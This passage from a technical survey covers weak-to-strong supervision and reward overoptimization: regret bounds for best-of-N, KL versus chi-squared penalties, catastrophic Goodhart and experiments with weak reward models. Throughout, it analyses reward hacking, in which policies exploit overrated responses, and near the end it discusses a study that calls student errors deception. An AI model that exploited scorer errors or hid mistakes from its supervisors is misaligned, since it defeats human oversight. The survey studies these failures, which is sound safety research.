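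Maximizing the score alone is not a projection, since it simply puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. Adding the KL penalty turns it into one. Let π_score be the policy given by the exponential formula above, and let π_true be the policy that the same formula gives with the true reward in place of the score. Maximizing the penalized score is then equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π_score), with the trained policy in the first position. This is the reverse KL for which Mulgund and Pabbaraju proved their theorem. If the available policies form a convex set that contains π_true, and training finds the exact minimizer π, their inequality becomes

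KL(π_true ‖ π) ≤ KL(π_true ‖ π_score) − KL(π ‖ π_score).

A misfit bound therefore exists for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the first term on the right, which replaces the supervisor's error, can be large even when the scorer's average error is small. In the example, the same scorer, with an average squared error of 0.001, gives a term of about 0.018 nats when β is 0.1 and about 4 nats when β is 0.02. At the lower β, the penalty is weaker and the policy defined by the scorer consists almost entirely of exploits.

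The last term, the misfit, reduces the bound only if the network can't reproduce π_score. A network that can represent every policy has no misfit, and training leads it to π_score. Being unable to produce exploits helps a network because this limitation creates misfit. A theorem of the same form still holds, but it protects the developer only if the policy is unable to exploit the scorer.

### Between fixed labels and reinforcement learning

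Search breaks these assumptions in stages, and several common ways of using a weak supervisor lie between the two extremes.

| Setting | Who draws the inputs | Which theorems still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | Nature, from a fixed distribution | All of them, under their own conditions |
| Weakly labelled preference pairs | The reference policy or earlier policies, before fitting starts | Expansion and misfit bounds, for the error on pairs of this kind |
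| Supervision on the student's own samples | The student | Awano and Suzuki, if the student's distribution stays frozen; otherwise the bounds hold for one round at a time |
| Best-of-N | The reference policy draws the candidates, and the scorer picks one | Bounds on the scorer's error hold for the candidates, but not for the returned response |
| Full reinforcement learning | The current policy, which depends on all earlier scores | No error bound from fixed-label training; Rad and colleagues, if the scorer's errors are random |

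Preference pairs are close to fixed labels, and the cross-entropy version of the misfit bound covers them. But the pairs may contain very little information about exploits. If the reference policy in the example generates 10,000 pairs, only about eight will pair a good response with an exploit. A weak supervisor that got all eight wrong could still be right on about 99.8% of the pairs in which one response is truly better. Even a perfect supervisor would have only those eight pairs to show that good responses are better than exploits.

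A student that supplies its own samples searches for high scores only if those samples change in response to the scores. In Awano and Suzuki's theorem, the strong model generates the inputs, but they don't change in this way. Training on the student's own samples is also no benefit in itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* describes a student that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition. After training to match a weaker teacher's probabilities on its own samples, it scored about 50%, slightly below the teacher's 51.3%. The misfit theory would predict this result for a student able to copy its supervisor.

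*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. This is because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while standard policy-gradient training also depends on the differences between them. If the scores are in the right order but nearly equal, the policy may improve very slowly.

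### What the theorems can still do for a scorer

A defender of the theory could point out that the theorems do cover fitting a reward model, because that stage trains on fixed labels. If weak-to-strong training makes the reward model more accurate than its supervisor, the search starts with a better scorer.

The defender could add that mild selection changes the distribution very little. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so the average squared error on the returned responses is at most N times the original error. In the example, this limit is 0.01 at N = 10, which already achieves nearly all the available improvement.

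There is also evidence that realistic errors can stay under control in reinforcement learning. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a deployed set of software tests that wrongly passed some programs. Training against these tests did not increase the share of wrongly passed programs in any of three model families. Rad and colleagues would predict this result for a scorer with a positive J. However, close to half of the reward for wrongly passed programs went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

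This is a good defence of the theorems for small N and strong penalties, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop optimizing. If exploits in the example were 100 times rarer, best-of-N could search roughly 100 times as many candidates before the same damage occurred, and a developer without true labels doesn't know how rare exploits are. Huang and colleagues note that in practice it may be impossible to know the N at which overoptimization begins, especially for each prompt separately.

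Which errors the reward model corrects also matters. With suitable convex classes, weak-to-strong training on the scores in the example could produce either of two students. Student A gives every exploit a score of 0.7 instead of 1. Student B correctly gives half of the exploits 0 but still gives the other half 1. Both score all other responses correctly.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
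| Average squared error | 0.00049 | 0.0005 |
| Misfit with the weak scorer | 0.00009 | 0.0005 |
| Upper limit on the error from the misfit bound | 0.00091 | 0.0005 |
| True reward of best-of-N at N = 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| True reward of best-of-N at N = 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The two students have almost the same average error, about half that of the weak scorer. Student A rates exploits below good responses, so best-of-N almost never returns one. With Student B, the collapse still happens, but at about twice as many candidates. The misfit bound gives Student B the better guarantee, so a developer who relied on it to choose a reward model would pick the one that fails.

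## Proofs about maximizing an imperfect reward

A separate body of theory covers reward maximization, which the weak-to-strong theorems leave out. Given a reward model with some average error on the reference policy's responses, it analyzes how much true reward a developer can get by maximizing the model's scores. Many of the ideas come from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must choose actions using a fixed dataset and can't try them out first.

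### From average error to regret

Most of these results need a measure of how far a policy has moved towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For a single prompt x, the policy coverage coefficient is

C(π) = E over y drawn from π of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

C(π) is the average, over responses sampled from π, of each response's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical and is larger otherwise. It is different from the label coverage in the expansion theorems, and here a low value is good.

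The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let ε² be the average of (r̂ − r\*)² under the reference policy.

1. The average error under π is the sum of π(y)·|r̂(y) − r\*(y)| over all responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y) turns this sum into an average under the reference policy, of the ratio π/π_ref times the error.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares.
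3. The average square of the ratio under the reference policy is C(π), and the average square of the error is ε².

The result is the change-of-distribution inequality:

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

The earlier example with three types of response shows when this limit is tight. There, 39.9% of the reference policy's responses are good, 0.1% are overrated exploits, and ε² is 0.001.

| Policy | C(π) | Limit on the average error | Actual average error |
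|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Always good | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Half good, half exploits | 251 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always exploits | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The coefficient doesn't depend on where the errors are, so it can only give the worst case. The limit is therefore nearly exact for policies that seek out the errors and loose for policies that avoid them.

Regret needs this inequality twice. Suppose a search produces a policy π̂ whose average score is at least as high as that of the comparison policy π\*. Then π̂ can have a lower true reward only if the scorer underrates π\* or overrates π̂, so

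regret ≤ √(C(π\*) · ε²) + √(C(π̂) · ε²).

The first term is small if the comparison policy gives responses that the reference policy also gives fairly often. In the example, it is 0.05 for the always-good policy. The second term depends on the policy the search finds, and it reaches 1 if that policy gives only exploits. Much of this theory is about controlling the second term.

### A limit that no algorithm can beat

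Some regret is unavoidable however cleverly an algorithm uses the scores. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any value C from 16 up to the largest coefficient that a policy can have, there is a problem on which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

In this problem the reward model's average squared error is at most ε², and the comparison policy's coefficient is at most C. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, the regret is at least 0.08.

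The proof uses a scorer that gives every response 0. Huang and colleagues then choose the true reward based on the policy that the algorithm produces. If that policy has moved far from the reference policy, they compare it with the reference policy and assign the true reward to responses that the algorithm made less likely. If it has stayed close, they compare it with a policy that did move far, and assign the true reward to responses that policy made more likely. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because the scores are the same in both.

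This is a worst case over all true rewards consistent with the average error. A particular scorer may be much safer, and an algorithm given the locations of the errors could do better. In the three-type example, best-of-N has a regret of only 0.013 at N = 10.

### What best-of-N achieves

For best-of-N, the regret bound has two terms. Leaving out constant factors, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

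regret ≲ C(π\*) · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The bound holds once N is somewhat larger than C(π\*) · ln(1/ε). The first term is the loss from not drawing a good enough candidate, which falls as N grows. The second is the loss from the scorer's errors on the response that best-of-N returns. Best-of-N multiplies any response's probability by at most N, so its coefficient is at most N, and the second term then follows from the change-of-distribution inequality.

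The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical procedure that uses π\* to choose among the same N candidates so that its output imitates π\*. The imitation is close when N is large enough. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, so on every set of candidates its choice scores at least as high as the hypothetical procedure's. Best-of-N can therefore be worse than that procedure only because of errors in the scorer.

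In the three-type example, with the policy that is always good as π\*, the terms are as follows.

| N | First term | Second term | Sum | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

The bound correctly falls and then rises as N grows, which explains why there is a best N. But its minimum is at about 67 candidates, while the true reward peaks at 12, so the bound is too imprecise to find the best N.

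Even with the best N, the bound for best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the limit for all algorithms shrinks as ε. If the root-mean-square error ε fell by a factor of 1,000, the limit would fall by the same factor, but the bound for best-of-N would fall by a factor of only about 100. Huang and colleagues show that a better proof couldn't improve this rate, because for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has a regret of order ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even though the comparison policy's coefficient is small.

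Best-of-N does better if the largest ratio π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), not just the average, is small. The first term then shrinks exponentially in N, so a moderate number of candidates is enough, and the regret scales with ε, as in the lower limit. This covers tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, the policy that gives only its right answers makes each of them five times as probable, so the average and largest ratios are both 5.

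With finer rewards, the largest and average ratios can differ greatly. For example, a comparison policy might almost always behave like the reference policy, but once in 1,000 times give a brilliant response that the reference policy gives once in a million. Its largest ratio would then be 1,000, and its average ratio about 2.

### A penalty that matches the error

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which controls both how many good candidates it finds and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two by maximizing

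E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · ½(C(π) − 1).

The quantity ½(C(π) − 1) is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and it replaces the KL divergence in the usual penalty. The coefficient C(π) also bounds the reward model's error, so the penalty grows as a policy's score becomes less reliable. Researchers call this approach pessimism because it judges each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward.

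For the policy that maximizes this objective exactly, the regret bound takes only a few steps.

1. The scorer overrates any policy by at most √(C(π) · ε²). This is at most ½βC(π) + ε²/(2β), because the geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean.
2. The penalty already subtracts ½β(C(π) − 1). The penalized score therefore exceeds the true reward by at most β/2 + ε²/(2β), whatever the policy.
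3. The chosen policy's penalized score is at least that of π\*. The penalized score of π\* is in turn at least its true reward minus √(C(π\*) · ε²) and minus its own penalty.

Putting these together gives

regret ≤ √(C(π\*) · ε²) + ½β · C(π\*) + ε²/(2β).

The bound no longer depends on the coefficient of the chosen policy, so it holds even if some policies could exploit the scorer badly. With β = √(ε²/C(π\*)), the right side is 2√(C(π\*) · ε²), which has the same form as the lower limit and is eight times as large.

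A KL penalty doesn't give this protection. The best policy under it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds some cutoff, and is zero below it. Here is the share of exploits that each penalty allows in the three-type example.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
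|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20% |

The formula above sets β = 0.02, which gives a true reward of 0.79. The two penalties measure distance differently, so equal values of β aren't equally strict. But the KL policy goes from mostly good responses to mostly exploits within a narrow range of β, while the chi-squared policy changes much more gradually.

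InferenceTimePessimism, a method from Huang and colleagues, applies the chi-squared penalty without any training. It draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff. It then accepts each response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one accepted. About 1/β draws are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Further draws bring the result closer to the penalized policy, so the guarantee doesn't degrade as N grows. The true reward may still fall if it started above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level.

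The best β for this method depends on C(π\*) and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. The method may also be too cautious when the scorer already underrates responses. Huang and colleagues prove that any method matching the lower limit needs at least about 1/ε draws. With ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 draws, while best-of-N needs roughly 100 to reach its own, weaker guarantee.

The same penalty works during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO measures how much the policy favours a response by the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, and the paper's method, χPO, adds the ratio itself to this logarithm. With n preference pairs, and β tuned to the comparison policy, the regret is at most of order √(C(π\*)/n), omitting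 factors that depend on the number of policies under consideration and exponentially on the range of the rewards.

They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses. The safe response has a true reward of ½ and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n), have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the fourth response has a reward of 0. A dataset of n pairs may well contain neither rare response, so the fitted reward model can easily swap their rewards. If it does and n is 10,000, a KL-penalized policy with β = 0.05 gives the rare response with a true reward of 0 about 69% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.01, the policy gives that response at most 1% of the time.

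A looser comparison would understate how well the KL policy can do, since with β = 0.1 it gives the worthless response only about 1.5% of the time. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a more complex problem on which DPO fails for every choice of β.

Unlike the other results in this section, this one also covers learning the reward. It assumes that the preference labels come from the true reward with random noise, and that the policies available to training include the best one under the penalty. More preference pairs therefore bring the error towards zero, but this again depends on the labels having no systematic mistakes.

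### Judging by win rate

The case against best-of-N depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring it differently. Block also co-wrote the paper that found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block change three parts of the set-up.

Performance becomes the win rate: the probability that a response from the policy has a higher true reward than one from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. The scorer's quality becomes its pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the average disagreement between its rankings and the true ones on pairs of reference responses. A reversed ranking counts as 1, and a tie in only one of the two rankings counts as ½. Finally, they replace the coverage coefficient with the excess at M, the part of the comparison policy's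 probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's:

excess(M) = the sum over y of max(π\*(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0).

Sriraman and Block argue that this fits practice better. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and developers often evaluate chat models by win rate. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect best-of-N.

With these measures, the loss of win rate compared with π\* is at most of order

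N · ε_pw · ln(1/ε_pw) + excess(N / ln(1/ε_pw)).

They also prove that on some problems no algorithm can do better than the smallest value of M · ε_pw + excess(M), up to a constant. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N reaches this limit apart from a logarithmic factor.

The earlier lower bounds don't carry over because they rely on rare responses with unusually high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Suppose the reference policy gives a response with a reward of 100 once in 10,000 draws, and no other response has a reward above 1. A policy that always gives that response has an average reward of 100 and a win rate of 99.995%. A policy that picks at random from the best 1% of responses has an average reward of at most about 2, but its win rate is still 99.5%.

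Large N still causes reward hacking, because the first term grows with N. In the three-type example, best-of-N wins 79% of the time at N = 10 but only 48% at N = 1,000, slightly worse than a single draw.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. The loss of win rate is then at most of order M · ε_pw + excess(M) + 1/N, and no term grows with N. With M = 10 in the example, the top tenth of the reference policy's responses contains all the exploits, but they make up only 1% of that tenth, so the true reward settles near 0.79 as N grows. With M = 1,000, the top group would consist entirely of exploits, so the choice of M matters as much as the choice of N did before.

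The chi-squared method loses its advantage under this measure. For any number C, there are problems on which it loses at least C times as much win rate as the top-group method, even with the best β. The two papers are consistent, because a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee small regret in expected reward.

Which measure is better depends on the application. Win rate seems reasonable for chat, where a true numerical reward may not exist. But it measures the risk of rare disasters poorly, because giving a dangerous response once in 1,000 times lowers a policy's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

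### Rare but enormous errors

The coverage results above assume that rewards have a fixed range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drop this assumption and study whether a KL penalty can control very large errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the penalty can control them depends on the tail of the distribution of X, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare.

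A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t eventually shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t, for example as 1/t³. Normal distributions and distributions with a bounded range are light-tailed.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. To construct one, take all responses that score above t and raise their total probability to c/t. This raises the average proxy reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

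(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

Let c be 10 and P(U > t) be 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it gives one only once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. With a light tail, such as P(U > t) = e^(−t), the divergence for the same increase is about 10 nats at either threshold.

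If the true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the KL divergence is near zero. So if errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

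The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a policy trained with a fixed penalty would drift far from the reference policy, which might allow the true reward to rise too. They also note that limiting the range of the reward prevents the problem but can introduce other errors when the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

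Kwa and colleagues prove a positive result for light-tailed errors. If X and V are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best KL-penalized policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. They say in their discussion that this requires X to be independent of V, but their formal theorem omits this condition.

Independence matters a great deal here. In the three-type example the errors have a fixed range, so they are light-tailed, but they occur only on worthless responses, and a weak KL penalty doesn't keep the policy from exploiting them. (The true reward in that example also has an upper limit, so the theorem wouldn't apply anyway.)

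Selecting responses for high proxy reward can fail to keep raising the true reward, even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all responses with a very high proxy reward are then ordinary responses with a large positive error, because a true reward that high is much rarer. Their average true reward therefore stays near 1 or below, however high the selection threshold. By a similar theorem about selection, the average would rise without limit if the errors were independent of the true reward and had a light enough tail.

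Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues still observed overoptimization.

### Errors along the way

The results so far describe the policy that a search would end with. Reinforcement learning moves towards that policy in small steps, and developers stop long before the end, so the policies it passes through on the way matter too. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient training, in which each step changes the model in the direction that raises its average score fastest.

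They analyse a simplified model with one prompt, a finite list of responses and no sampling noise. Each response has a fixed list of features, and a weighted sum of these gives the response's logit, the number that determines its probability. If no two responses share features and every feature list has length 1, the logit of response y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average score of the current policy).

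Training therefore makes a response more likely if it scores above the current average, and does so faster if the response is already common. This gives a way to classify reward errors by their effect on learning.

| Error | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score below the policy's starting average | The response isn't the best one | Benign |
| Wrong score for a very improbable response | Training is short enough | Benign |
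| Low score for a mediocre response | It starts out more probable than the best response | Beneficial |
| Middling score for a bad response | It starts out more probable than the best response | Harmful, slows learning |
| Score for a bad response above that of the best one | Training can reach the bad response | Harmful, reward hacking |

The first row assumes that a response doesn't share many features with high-scoring ones, which could pull its logit up.

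The second row seems reassuring about rare exploits. Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues makes it precise. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on some set of responses, by at most Δ. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting point. Up to time T, the two policies differ by at most τ in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses), provided the set's initial probability is at most

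2τ / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature list. With B = 1, Δ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the condition tightens very quickly.

| Training time T | Largest initial probability allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 24 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 530 trillion |

Each additional unit of time divides the allowed initial probability by about 22,000. In an easy problem with two equally probable responses, with rewards of 1 and −1, raising the better one from 50% to 90% takes about 3.3 units of time. By then, the condition allows an initial probability of only about 10⁻¹⁶. Exploits that start at 0.1%, as in the three-type example, satisfy the condition only until T = 0.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so rare errors may stay harmless for much longer, but the proposition can't guarantee this for a training run of useful length.

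The beneficial errors are more surprising. In a hypothetical case, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward starts at about −0.82. Both responses are well above it, but the mediocre one is 100 times as common, so its logit grows about 89 times as fast. As the mediocre response becomes more common, the average rises towards 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above the average and has become less likely, so training stalls with the policy giving the mediocre response almost every time.

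Suppose the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The best response is the only one with an above-average reward, so only its logit rises at the start, and training moves towards it directly. In this setting, Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved by the error grows without limit as the best response's starting probability p goes to zero.

Training time is at least of order p^(−14/13) with the correct scores and at most of order 1/p with the wrong score. These rates are fairly close, so the proof alone guarantees a large relative speed-up only for extremely small p. The effect also depends on the features. If the mediocre and best responses share features, learning one may help the model learn the other. If their features are opposed, training may never reach the best response.

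The same argument applies to exploits. In the three-type example, the exploit has the highest score, and good responses come second but start with a much higher probability. The policy should therefore shift toward good responses first, which would delay its shift toward exploits, perhaps for a long time. A scorer that underrated good responses would remove this delay, so an error that is beneficial when the top-scoring response is truly the best could be harmful when that response is an exploit. A developer who can't distinguish these two cases won't know whether the error is beneficial or harmful.

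### The reward model is a given

Apart from χPO, all of these results take the reward model as given. Huang and colleagues deliberately leave out its training and treat its average error as a fixed number in their bounds. The theorems are the same whether the scores come from a weak supervisor, a strong student trained on that supervisor's labels, or a careful human. If a weak supervisor gives the scores directly, ε² is the supervisor's error, and these proofs don't show how a stronger model could reduce it.

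A stronger model does help by giving good responses more often. If good responses make up 1% of the reference policy's output, a policy that gives only those responses has a coefficient of 100. If they make up 40%, its coefficient is 2.5, and the chi-squared method's guarantee improves by a factor of about six with the same scorer. But the proofs account for the model's strength only through these probabilities. Huang and colleagues treat the reference policy as a black box that produces responses and their probabilities, and leave the use of its internal representations to future work. A strong model might well represent the difference between a good response and an exploit when its supervisor can't tell them apart. Weak-to-strong training depends on such knowledge, but the regret bounds have no term for it.

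## Experiments with weak labels, weak reward models and selection by score

Testing whether weak labels can produce an accurate reward model is fairly easy because it requires only a fixed set of response pairs with known answers. Finding out what happens when a strong model maximizes the resulting scores is harder, because it requires a trained policy and a trustworthy way to judge the new responses that policy writes. Most of the experiments therefore test the reward model's accuracy or train a policy on pairs that someone else's model wrote.

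### Reward models tested as predictors

Burns and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023, on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. This was their least successful task, and students almost never recovered more than a fifth of the performance gap, even when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. On 22 language benchmarks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on these benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The best method for reward modelling was to first fine-tune the student on the text of the data without labels, but the results remained poor.

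The training and test data in these experiments came from the same source. Le and colleagues also tested models on data from other sources, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a similar pair of Qwen models was used. Each supervisor learned from true labels on half of one dataset's training data and labelled the other half for the student. The researchers then tested both models on all three datasets in the category. The datasets differ in many ways, including prompt length, which averages 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the source of the labels, which is human preferences in some datasets and GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

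These are the accuracies, in percent, for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Test data | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong model with true HelpSteer3 labels | Strong model with true labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 72.6 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student is only slightly better than chance. Le and colleagues conclude that success on familiar data can hide failure on unfamiliar data. This is true of the student's accuracy, but much less true of its lead over the supervisor. Across all their experiments with ordinary training on weak labels, the student beat its supervisor in 9 of 12 tests on familiar data and in 22 of 24 on unfamiliar data. Its average lead was 1.2 points on familiar data and 2.4 on unfamiliar data.

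The weak labels also account for little of the lost accuracy. On unfamiliar data, the student scored on average 6.4 points below a strong model trained on true labels from the test dataset. A strong model trained on true labels from the student's own dataset scored 5.2 points below that same model, so the weak labels added only about 1.2 points to the gap.

Searching hard for high scores tends to select responses that a HelpSteer3 model overrates, but the Anthropic Helpful dataset wasn't chosen for containing such responses. Changing datasets may therefore cause a much smaller loss than the search does.

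Le and colleagues reduced the loss with a method called ANCHOR, which penalizes differences between the student's hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally for each token) and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. ANCHOR cut the part of the loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. This fits the idea that the student's advantage comes from its pretrained representation, which the misfit proofs hold fixed. But the weakest of the three penalties they tried generally worked best, so some change in the representation seems useful. Even with ANCHOR, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

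Le and colleagues trained no policies, but they used the Llama reward models to choose among four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When trained on HelpSteer3, the ordinary student chose the best response 45.2% of the time and the ANCHOR student 48.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Better pairwise accuracy therefore helped in choosing among a few responses. Four candidates are too few to reveal the rare, overrated responses that a search over many more might find.

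### Policies trained on weakly labelled pairs

A developer can also train a policy directly on weakly labelled pairs. Tao and Li (2025) did this in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, using OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, as the supervisor. They trained the supervisor on human preferences between chatbot responses, then used it to label more pairs from the same dataset. They trained larger students on these pairs with DPO, and matching students on the original human labels. A large, separate reward model then scored the students' responses.

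Students trained on weak labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels at every size. The average scores were 4.84 and 4.63, respectively, for students with 1.3 billion parameters, and 6.91 and 6.69 for those with 13 billion. The supervisor's size made little difference. The smallest student scored 4.78 with labels from a supervisor ten times as large as OPT-125M and 4.91 with labels from one based on Llama-3-8B. It scored 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which Tao and Li prompted for its preferences without training it on the dataset.

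When OPT-125M disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better response in nearly half of the cases, so the human labels seem to contain many errors. A small model trained on many such labels may average out some of the errors before its own labels are used to train a student. These results therefore don't mean that OPT-125M is better than people at recognizing good responses. GPT-4, used as a second judge on 100 prompts, rated the two kinds of student about equally.

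Tao and Li scored the students' own responses only after training. Their experiment compares sources of labels, not degrees of optimization, so it can't show whether the true reward would have fallen under stronger optimization. The final measure is also a learned reward model, which may have its own errors.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, transfer a different kind of information. They first align a weak model, meaning that they train it to follow preferences, and keep copies from before and after. For each response in a fixed dataset, they compute how much alignment changed the logarithm of its probability. The strong student then learns to make a matching change by minimizing the average of

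(1/|y|) · ( γ · log[ π_strong(y | x) / π_strong,ref(y | x) ] − log[ π_weak,after(y | x) / π_weak,before(y | x) ] )²,

where |y| is the length of the response and γ controls how far the student moves from its starting point.

This is regression on fixed inputs, as in the misfit theory, but the target is the policy that would maximize a reward under a KL penalty. The change in the weak model's log-probabilities serves as the reward. The loss measures how well the student matches this policy only on responses in the dataset, which may be quite different from the student's own.

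Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters to write summaries with a length between 20 and 30. The reward was 0 for a summary in that range and −1 otherwise. They then transferred the change to a model of 7 billion parameters, which did about as well as one trained on the reward directly. This shows that the transfer works when the reward is exact, but not whether it works when the reward has errors that a policy can exploit.

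On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to harder prompts, the method raised the win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 39.7% to 49.6%. The weak model's win rate was only 2.4% before alignment, so a model that answers poorly can still provide a useful direction for improvement. However, the preferences behind that direction came from UltraFeedback rather than a weak judge, so the experiment leaves open whether a weak model's judgments are good enough.

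*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined where a student makes its errors, which average scores don't show, by giving the student two conflicting goals. A weak supervisor trained it to prefer harmless responses, while a second training signal either rewarded harmful predictions directly or trained it to be helpful. The paper classed the answer to a test comparison as known to a model if the model, after training on true labels, gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

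Yang and colleagues then collected the comparisons that the student got right without the second goal but wrong with it, and measured the share for which the strong model knew the answer and the weak model didn't. For reward models, this share was around 0.2 or higher, and exceeded 0.5 in some experiments with the smallest supervisor. It rose with the gap between the two models. Some of this rise is expected because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, but the share grew faster than the number of comparisons that only the strong model knew how to answer. Policies trained with DPO and SimPO, a similar method, showed the same pattern. All of this training used fixed pairs, without scoring the student's own responses.

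Yang and colleagues call the pattern deception, but it has a simpler explanation. Where the supervisor is unsure, its label is close to 0.5 and does little to counter the second training signal, so those answers would change first even if the student had no information about what its supervisor knew. In the policy experiments, the student saw only which response the supervisor preferred. These preferences are presumably wrong more often where the supervisor is unsure, so they would also do less to counter that signal.

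Yang and colleagues were puzzled that keeping only the supervisor's correct and confident labels didn't reduce the problem. The same explanation may apply here, because this filter removes the labels from the cases where the supervisor is unsure, leaving none there to counteract the second goal. Using a model of intermediate size as a bridge between supervisor and student helped somewhat, perhaps because it could label more of those cases confidently.

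Whatever their cause, errors in these places are a particular problem if the same weak model later acts as a scorer, because it is poorly suited to detecting them.

### Scoring the student's own outputs

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* gives one of the closest comparisons between imitating a weak model and using it to supply a reward. The student has 7 billion parameters and the teacher has 1.5 billion. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%. Imitating this teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 56.7% to about 50%. When the reward was instead the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher's log-probabilities, the same student reached 63.1%.

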